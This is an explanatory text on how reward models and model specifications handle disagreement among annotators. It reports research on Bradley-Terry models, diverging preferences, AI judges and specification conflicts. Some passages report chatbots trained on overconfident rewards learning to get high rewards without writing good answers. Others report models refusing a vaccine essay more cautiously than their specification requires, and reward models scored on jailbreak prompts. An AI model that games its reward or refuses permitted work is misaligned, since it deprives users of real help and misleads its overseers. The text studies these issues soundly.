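Only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same probability as rewards of 103 and 102, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. If a share p of annotators prefer A, the gap that reproduces their split is

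r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

For the necklace answers, this is log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favor of the short one.

| Share who prefer A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

An even split gives a gap of zero whether annotators are indifferent between the answers or half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. As with toxicity labels, the shares alone can't distinguish the two cases.

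The gaps in the table apply when the developer trains on the annotators' shares or on every individual choice. If she keeps only the majority label, the loss on the necklace comparison is log(1 + e^−gap), which is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2, and 0.01 at a gap of 5. Because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, training pushes the gap upward without limit. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends or because similar comparisons have the opposite label. Majority votes still exaggerate the split, as they do with toxicity labels. If many comparisons divide people 60/40 and five annotators judge each one, the model will learn an average gap of about 0.77, nearly twice the correct 0.41.

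Even a correct gap can have a large effect in the third step. Suppose the chatbot initially gives short and long answers equally often. A simple way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot write eight answers and keep the highest-scoring one. If short answers always score slightly higher, the user will get a long answer only when all eight are long, which happens one time in 256. The result would be the same if 99 percent of annotators had preferred the short answer.

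Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot. If the penalty has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(gap/β). With a β of 1, the chatbot would give short answers 60 percent of the time, matching the annotators, but with a β of 0.1 it would give them about 98 percent of the time. If the gap is zero, training leaves the mix of answers unchanged.

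### How often do preferences diverge?

The necklace question and its two answers come from MultiPref, but the six-to-four split is invented. MultiPref is one of two datasets that *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses to study disagreement. The makers of both datasets had originally published only combined labels, and they helped the researchers release the individual judgements.

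MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, most of them to prompts from real users. Four annotators judged each pair, and could rate one answer significantly better, slightly better, or tied with the other. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

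They counted preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and left out pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. Preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so two annotators who strongly prefer opposite answers count 16 times as much as two who are one step apart.

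The filter removes the mildest disagreements, but a pair still counts as diverging if three annotators strongly prefer A and one slightly prefers B. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report pairs for which each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These make up 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs (15 percent) and 69 of the 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12 percent) that they held out for testing. Even these include pairs with one careless dissenter, and neither dataset has repeat judgements that would help identify such pairs.

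The original release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its makers excluded those with high annotator disagreement. A developer who trained and tested a reward model on that release would learn little about how the model handles such pairs.

### Which causes leave the label undefined?

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why preferences diverged, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers classified another 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

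| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task is beyond the chatbot | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
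| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Style, especially length, is the most common source of disagreement, and underspecified prompts account for about a fifth. Estimates from samples this small could easily be off by ten percentage points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the answers, as the linguist in the Sandri study did from tweets. The list has no category for gaps in the instructions to annotators, and "underspecified" refers only to what the user wrote.

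Whether any of these causes leaves a label undefined depends on what the annotators were asked. MultiPref's annotators said which answer they preferred, so each could be right about their own preference. But the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice, and the model has to learn one ranking for everybody. Suppose the coding rule is "choose the answer that is better for the user".

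An annotator can make a mistake even when the label is defined. If only one answer contains a false claim and she misses it, she might change her choice once someone points it out. The right choice is less clear when the answer with a small mistake is also much better written. The labeling rule may not settle which answer is better if it doesn't say how much accuracy matters compared with style.

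When a prompt is underspecified, there is often a correct label that the annotators don't know. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated the program by printing its command prompt. The user probably wanted one of these and could have told the annotators which. If he had nothing particular in mind, his intentions would not settle the label.

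The same applies to length. A user in a hurry may want 53 words about necklaces, and another may want every consideration explained. If annotators must judge the answers for users in general, and the rule doesn't say how to balance brevity against detail, the label is probably undefined. Labels that depend on aesthetic taste are even more likely to be undefined. One user asked for a bean recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and annotators who understand the request perfectly could still disagree about which version is better.

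When annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, the better answer depends on the developer's policy. For example, one MultiPref user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. A coding rule that says when the chatbot should refuse may settle which answer is better, even if annotators dislike the policy. Annotators must rely on their own views if the rule doesn't cover refusals.

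Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish tasks by how much they depend on personal judgement. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so they treat disagreement about it as noise. Identifying sexist language requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll expect no single correct label. The distinction helps when a task is clearly of one kind, but a single preference comparison can involve checking a sum, deciding what the user meant, and judging the tone. Two annotators may agree on all three and still choose different answers because they weigh them differently.

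### How reward models score contested pairs

If a reward model reflected annotators' disagreement, it would score two answers further apart when annotators agreed on the better one than when they were divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training some Bradley-Terry models on the majority labels and others on every annotator's choice. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it favored.

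| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, and most confident on pairs that strongly divided annotators. On HelpSteer2, they were only slightly less confident on diverging pairs. Training on every choice reduced their confidence on every kind of pair but didn't make them much better at separating diverging pairs from agreed ones.

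Zhang and colleagues emphasize that reward models are too decisive on contested pairs, which is true of the MultiPref model trained on majority labels. When at least one of four annotators dissents, the majority's share can't exceed 75 percent, but this model's confidence averaged almost 80 percent. The model trained on every choice averaged 66 percent on the diverging pairs, which is a plausible estimate of how people split. It failed more clearly on the agreed pairs, where it was no more confident even though no annotator had preferred the other answer.

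The models did recognize many ties, perhaps because tied answers tend to be similar. The answers in a contested pair may differ as much as those in a pair everyone agrees on, so the model needs to learn which differences divide people.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of hate-speech labels, hypothesises that combining judgements makes models, including reward models, overconfident on contested inputs, but it did not test reward models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, training some on majority labels and others on vote shares. The models trained on majority labels had larger reward gaps, and their probabilities were usually less accurate.

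For example, models trained on MultiPref were tested on the PPE-P benchmark using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50/50 scores 0.25. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236, while the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50/50. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the majority-label model did better (0.194 against 0.209), so overconfidence doesn't always hurt. It probably does less harm when one answer is clearly better.

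The majority label may also depend on who the annotators are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the expert and crowd annotators of MultiPref and found that their majorities picked opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. The two groups differed about as often when the chatbots being compared were closely matched as when one was much better. Disagreement could still gather on borderline cases, because a good chatbot and a bad one can write equally good answers to a particular prompt. Since each pair of answers had only four annotators, some of the reversals must also be due to chance.

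Both groups still ranked the six chatbots in the same order because their disagreements canceled out in the averages, which is reassuring if the goal is only to rank chatbots. But a reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so 9 percent of its training labels would be reversed if the developer hired one group instead of the other.

### Pooling people with different aims

Disagreement may also affect how a reward model ranks answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a choice depends on information the reward model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity or aims. They call this information hidden context.

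A Bradley-Terry model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity that some voting systems use. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair of answers compared equally often, a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

Suppose a chatbot has written a short, a medium and a long summary of a medical leaflet. The short one leaves out some side effects. The medium one is complete, and the long one adds only repetition. Sixty percent of annotators want brevity, so they prefer short to medium and medium to long. The other 40 percent want completeness, so they prefer medium to long and long to short.

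| | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The medium summary has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer the short one to it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives the medium summary a reward about 0.31 higher than the short one's. The model would therefore predict that 58 percent of people prefer the medium summary to the short one, when only 40 percent do.

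Although the medium summary might be a sensible compromise, it wins only because the data includes the long summary, which is nobody's first choice. If the developer removed the long summary, the short one would beat the medium one by 60 percent to 40. The short summary would also come first if the annotators who want brevity pretended to prefer the long summary to the medium one, because the medium summary's average would fall to 40 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

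Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 percent gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But four in five annotators vote against mentioning the grant, so the reward model scores an answer that mentions it 1.39 lower than one that doesn't.

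No training method could correct this using the comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only one unit each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.6, yet every annotator would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that ordinary slips are less of a problem, because the reward model will generally rank answers by their average benefit if the noise in people's judgements is similar for every answer.

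In practice, annotators rarely compare every possible answer to a prompt. With only two answers, the Borda count ranks the majority's choice first. Effects like the one in the leaflet example could still arise when a reward model learns from many prompts how people rank short, medium and long answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how large they would be.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data. In a dataset released by Anthropic, annotators compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then ran them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25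 percent for the model trained on both.

When annotators follow different coding rules, their pooled labels may conflict even though each rule is clear. A harmful answer can rank above a refusal under one rule because it is more helpful, and below it under the other. These labels conflict because the reward model's input doesn't include the rule each annotator used.

### Rewards with a spread

To make hidden context visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. The simplest version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that an annotator prefers A is

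P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a score on the normal curve into a probability. A larger spread moves the probability closer to one half.

One evenly split pair still can't show whether people are indifferent or strongly disagree, because the formula gives one half whenever the means are equal. Comparisons with other answers can help. A bland answer that everyone considers average will usually lose to good answers and beat bad ones. A divisive answer will win some votes and lose others against almost anything, so the model can fit those results better by giving the answer a large spread.

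When the researchers trained this model on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, differences between the answers' mean rewards accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in reward, respectively. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53 percent, a sign that something was missing. By itself, the model did not resist jailbreaks any better, and it preferred the harmful answer 30 percent of the time. When the researchers instead scored each answer near the bottom of its reward distribution, which penalizes divisive answers, the rate fell to 20 percent. The same change lowered the rate from 32 to 13 percent in a variant that assigned probabilities to a fixed set of reward values. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness hardly changed.

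Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using ties and the strength of annotators' preferences. Their model treats each annotator's reward for A minus her reward for B as a draw from a normal distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each label matches the share in the annotators' responses.

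Suppose two answers, A and B, have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79 percent of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20 percent will call it a tie, 23 percent will significantly prefer A, and 23 percent will significantly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model would assign a reward gap of zero in both cases.

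Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well reward models could identify contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted annotators' preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did. Another model, which predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point scores, reached 0.65. The best gain over the Bradley-Terry models was about 0.16 on each dataset.

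That is a clear improvement, but the best model would still rank the pairs wrongly about a third of the time. A developer who used it to set aside contested pairs would miss many of them and remove many pairs that annotators agree on. The spread, like a label distribution, doesn't show why annotators disagree.

Fang and colleagues identify another problem with learning a mean and a spread from simple choices. If one answer has a mean of 2, another has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula predicts that 76 percent of people will prefer the first. Doubling all four numbers gives the same prediction, so the comparisons can't determine the absolute size of the spread, though a ratio such as the 53 percent above isn't affected. Zhang and colleagues' fixed thresholds for ties and strong preferences help set the scale, but ordinary datasets record only which answer won.

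Fang and colleagues solve this by asking whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1 and an answer's score is normally distributed. If the answer has an 84 percent chance of clearing the low bar and a 50 percent chance of clearing the high one, its score must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69 and 50 percent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

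Adding these labels to a model that learns a mean and a spread from MultiPref raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 73 percent to between 78 and 82 percent, but did not clearly improve its accuracy on PPE-P. The extra labels came from other AI models, not people, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's judgement. It is also unclear whether a spread learned from those labels measures disagreement among people.

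Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a small chatbot. With the reward models trained on majority labels, the chatbot's quality soon declined during training, because it learned to write answers that got high rewards without being good. They measured quality with another reward model, so they don't show that people would have noticed the decline.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

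An annotator who has to choose between two answers can't say that both are fine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed this constraint by having three participants mark each answer to a prompt as acceptable or unacceptable and give reasons. A language model generated the prompts from topics in Malaysian online discussions. They covered contested matters in Malaysia, including religion, language and workplace politics. Language models also wrote three answers to each prompt. The final data covers 107 prompts and 20 participants from several ethnic groups.

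On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of participants. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations. Chua and colleagues argue that preference training would discard the second answer even though most participants accepted it.

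The 79 percent figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and it can't show that the answers suited different outlooks. The instructions may have encouraged participants to accept more by telling them that there was no single correct answer. Their written reasons are better evidence that the answers suited different outlooks, but the published examples are only illustrations.

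Two acceptable answers can still differ in quality, so these results don't show that a preference comparison between them would have had an undefined label. A reward model also gives every answer a score, so it doesn't discard the runner-up. But training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often the chatbot gives each answer, as in the necklace example.

In another of Chua and colleagues' examples, someone asks when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia itself was formed in 1963. Annotators who must choose between the two dates may disagree, but they would probably all prefer an answer that explained both.

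### AI judges and clarifying questions

Developers often use a language model instead of annotators to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a judge would call contested pairs ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74 percent of diverging pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner for 57 percent of diverging pairs, but for 65 percent of both strongly diverging pairs and agreed ones. Like the Bradley-Terry models, the judge was about as decisive when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed.

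The judge also had consistent preferences. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, it favored compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. When both answers refused, it favored those that encouraged the user to seek professional help and disfavored plain statements that the chatbot could not comply.

A chatbot can respond to an underspecified prompt by asking what the user means or by covering several interpretations. On a set of such prompts, the judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.9. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. They used one of their distributional reward models to find the benchmark's 50 most divisive prompts, eight of which were underspecified. A chatbot had asked for clarification on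 six of those eight, and it lost on five of the six.

The WildBench result is based on very few prompts, and all these results come from models available by early 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. A low score for a clarifying question isn't necessarily a mistake, because some users would rather have an imperfect answer than another question. But when the better answer depends on what the user meant, asking is the most direct way to find out. Training a chatbot on scores from a judge that rates clarifying questions low would teach it to guess instead of asking.

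Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested prompts from benchmarks that use AI judges. This would stop the judge from penalizing chatbots for handling those prompts reasonably. But the benchmark then couldn't show whether a chatbot asks for clarification when it should, so developers would need to test that separately.

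## What should an AI system be trained towards where people disagree?

A developer can try to settle disputed cases in advance by writing a specification, which states how her AI system should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's specification as a formal framework for model behavior.

In preference training, a specification can serve as the coding rule. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model picks which of two answers better follows a principle drawn at random from a constitution, and developers then train the chatbot on those choices. But a written rule settles a case only if whoever applies it can work out what it requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may take a principle such as "minimize harm" to cover only physical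 injury or to include hurt feelings as well, and may switch between the two unpredictably.

### Setting values against each other

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for cases that specifications fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus versions in which the user leans towards one of them. In one example, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud "will definitely save us 50%". The chatbot has to choose between doing as it is told and giving good business advice. More than 300,000 scenarios remained after the researchers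 removed refusals and near-duplicates.

Twelve models responded to each scenario: five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, and one each from Google and xAI. For each of the two values, an AI model scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The disagreement on a scenario is

D = the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores

Suppose six models score 6 on the first value and the other six score 2, while all twelve score 3 on the second. The standard deviations are 2 and 0, so D is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

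The researchers then tested whether OpenAI's five models had followed the Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and labelled each response "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". A response failed if most judges labelled it either "non-compliant" or "ambiguous", so some failures are only doubtful cases. The table gives the results for three random samples of 1,000 scenarios.

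| Scenarios sampled from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole collection | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues divided the OpenAI scenarios more finely, all five models failed 9.7 percent of those with the most disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with the least.

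"At least one fails" naturally rises with disagreement, because five different responses are more likely than five similar ones to include a bad one. The last column is more informative. Zhang and colleagues reason that if very different responses all break the specification, perhaps no response could have complied. The failures do cluster on particular scenarios. All five models failed together on about 5 percent of the scenarios in the bottom row, compared with the 0.2 percent or so expected if each model had failed independently and at the same rate. But this may also be because some requests are hard to handle well, or because the judges apply certain principles very strictly. At least one model complied on the other 95 percent or so of scenarios in that row, so strong disagreement usually doesn't mean that compliance was impossible.

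### Gaps in the text or differences in training?

One scenario that all five models failed was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One response emphasized fairness and another the market, and the judges decided that both broke the principle of taking an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that "objective" is open to interpretation. But a response that set out both arguments might have passed, so the example doesn't show that the principle was impossible to follow.

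In another scenario, all five models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good. The Model Spec allows users to ask for any point on a spectrum of opinion but also requires factual accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a conflict in the text. They also note that the Model Spec contains a similar example, in which the chatbot should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. If the same reasoning applies to the vaccine essay, the specification is clear and training has made the models more cautious than it requires. A limit of the method is that a search for disagreement between models would have missed this scenario, because all five refused.

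Disagreement among the twelve models could also come from training, since they were made by four companies with different aims. OpenAI's five models share a specification, but Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that nobody outside the company knows which version was used to train which model. In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the specification a "north star" and write that the company is still bringing its systems closer to it.

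A model's behavior can differ widely from what its developer's specification requires. Anthropic has since published a new constitution for Claude, and *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested models against both companies' documents. GPT-4o failed 70.7 percent of the strict requirements that apply to it in OpenAI's specification, according to the paper's main judge, an Anthropic model. Contradictions in the specification are unlikely to explain so many failures, so most of the failures probably reflect how OpenAI trained the model.

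The disagreement among Zhang and colleagues' three judges is better evidence of a problem in the specification's text, because all three read the same specification and responses. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42. The judges differed partly in strictness, with Claude 4 Sonnet flagging 48 percent of the responses and the other two about 36 percent. But no judge was consistently the strictest, and the researchers read through the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles.

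For example, a parent asked the chatbot for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it wrote one. The o3 judge accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. Both judges had the full response, and no further fact about it would show whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. The compliance label seems undefined for much the same reason as the label of the "head examined" comment, where the rule left open what counts as a group.

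Judges are also trained models, so they can misread a clear rule. The study had no panel of people apply the Model Spec to the same responses, which would have been a useful check.

A developer who reports how often her chatbot complies should therefore name the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models judge the same stored responses, the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same, but a single chatbot's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

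### Looking for contradictions in the text

Xie and colleagues examined the specification itself, which avoided the problem of training. They divided the August 18, 2026 edition of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behavior. The document ranks its sections by authority, so a higher rule overrides a lower one. They call two rules inconsistent if both have the same authority and some possible situation triggers both, but no response could satisfy both even after the chatbot takes the document's examples and exceptions into account.

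An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched groups of related rules for such pairs. For each pair, it had to describe a situation, explain why no response would satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without those requirements, the same model reported 221 candidates, of which three held up. Most apparent contradictions in the Model Spec evidently disappear when someone reads the surrounding text.

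In one of the five, a program asks a chatbot to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and output nothing else. The chatbot can't follow both of its rules here, because one requires it to give the translation without comment and another requires it to point out false premises.

Another of the five is less convincing. A mother describes putting her child at risk, then writes "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule allows the chatbot to be politely reassuring, and another forbids flattery. But the first rule doesn't require reassurance, so a chatbot that declines to flatter her satisfies both. The pair doesn't seem to meet Xie and colleagues' own definition.

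OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. But the method finds only contradictions between rules. Even in a consistent document, a vague word or a request that no rule covers can leave the right response undefined.

### Borrowing from the courts

He et al. compare specifications to statutes. Courts also have to apply general wording to cases its drafters never imagined, but they have precedents, records of what the legislators intended, and appeals. Constitutional AI has no equivalent to these. To test Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the researchers had GPT-4 operate an elevator during a lockdown. It locked a couple inside to protect them from a virus, and later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

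To measure how much interpretations differ, researchers rewrote 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution as rules and had five AI models judge whether chatbot responses followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, on more than 85 percent. One of the two required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The conversations were real and randomly selected, so most of them presumably had nothing to do with equality. The rule doesn't state when it applies, so judges can reasonably disagree about whether a pasta recipe breaks it.

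The researchers then gave the judges instructions based on legal canons, which are conventions for interpreting statutes. One instruction was to keep to the narrow wording of the rule, and another was to follow its broader purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges generally agreed more when they all had the same instruction, though for some rules only a few of the twelve instructions increased agreement. A developer still has to choose an instruction, and the narrow and broad interpretations sometimes led to opposite verdicts.

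They also had an AI model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which here is 0 when all interpretations lead to the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. The rule that a response "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty became a rule that it "must not promote or condone" them, and its average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The other four rules also ended below 0.1.

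Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the pasta recipe suggests there was one. The recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the old rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Much of the new agreement may come from replacing a duty to speak out with a ban that almost any ordinary response satisfies. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what a rule's author intended. As with clearer coding rules, agreement doesn't show that the original rule already contained the answer.

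They also accept that vagueness can be useful. A legislature may choose a broad standard because it can't foresee every case. Guo and Wolfe likewise call the Model Spec a "living document" that changes as OpenAI finds new cases that need a rule. Until OpenAI adds a rule, something else has to determine what the chatbot learns.

### One request, three responses

In the earlier example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Suppose 60 percent of users want a short answer, A, and 40 percent want a long one, B. Each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. The chatbot could instead ask whether the user wants a quick recommendation or a full comparison. Everyone values this question at 0.7, because it leads to their preferred answer after a delay.

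| Response | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | First choice of | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B (long) | 0 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Question | 0.7 | 0.7 | nobody | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A developer who follows the majority's first choice will train the chatbot to give the short answer. If she maximizes the average value to users or the value to the worse-off group, she will train it to ask, although asking is nobody's first choice. All three rules use the same facts about users, so adding annotators would measure those facts more precisely but wouldn't show which rule to use.

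The last two rules would lead to different responses if the numbers changed slightly. If users valued the question at 0.5, the short answer would have the highest average, but the question would still be best for the worse-off group. The same would happen if the question were still worth 0.7 but 80 percent of users wanted a short answer instead of 60 percent.

### What can be said for each target

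A sharper rule, such as "keep shopping advice under 100 words", is predictable. Users can read it and complain about it, and AI judges will probably agree on how to apply it. Zhang and colleagues recommend clarifying specifications wherever models disagree. But a sharper rule records the developer's decision without helping her make it, and this one gives 40 percent of users an answer they value at 0, just as the majority's first choice does.

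Majority voting is simple, and the developer doesn't need to know how strongly anyone feels. The main objection is that ignoring strength of feeling lets a mild preference held by 60 percent outweigh a strong preference held by 40 percent. Chua and colleagues object that picking one winner also hides how much support the other answers had. In their Malaysian study, the first of the three answers won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, but a majority found each answer acceptable on between 73 and 80 prompts.

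Tie-breaking could account for most of that contrast. With only three votes per answer, ties must have been common. If participants had accepted each answer at random at its overall rate, and every tie had gone to the answer listed first, the expected numbers of wins would be about 58, 35 and 14. So the figures don't show that participants favored the first answer, or that a larger panel would produce the same winner. A training target can depend heavily on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

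Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, offers many other rules. Chua and colleagues cite Conitzer and colleagues (2024) to support treating the choice among these rules as normative. In the necklace case, the short answer beats each alternative by 60 percent to 40 percent in a head-to-head vote. It also has the highest Borda count, at 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for the question and 40 percent for the long answer, so an ordinary reward model would favor it too under the idealized conditions described earlier. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, the question wins if everybody accepts whatever they value above 0.5. Social choice theory therefore doesn't determine which response to train towards, but using it requires the developer to state and defend her rule.

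Maximizing the average takes strength of preference into account, but the developer has to measure that strength and compare it between people. Suppose users who want a short answer care twice as much as the others, so that the short answer is worth 2 to them and the question is worth 1.4. The short answer then has the higher average, at 1.2 compared with 1.12 for the question. Preference comparisons can't show whether these users care twice as much, and users would have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

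Other researchers want to protect whichever group does worst. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) as optimizing for the worst-served group instead of the population average. The 2025 paper also suggests measuring "minority regret", how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a system trained for it alone. In the necklace case, the minority's regret is 1 if the chatbot gives the short answer and 0.3 if it asks.

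This target guards against a system that ignores the same people every time, but it can also give a very small group control. If only 1 percent of users wanted the long answer, the short one would have an average value of 0.99, but the worst-off rule would still choose the question. The developer must also decide how to group people, and demographic groups have turned out to predict individual judgements poorly. If she instead groups annotators by how they label, a few careless ones might form the worst-off group, and the chatbot would be trained to satisfy them.

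### More than one behavior

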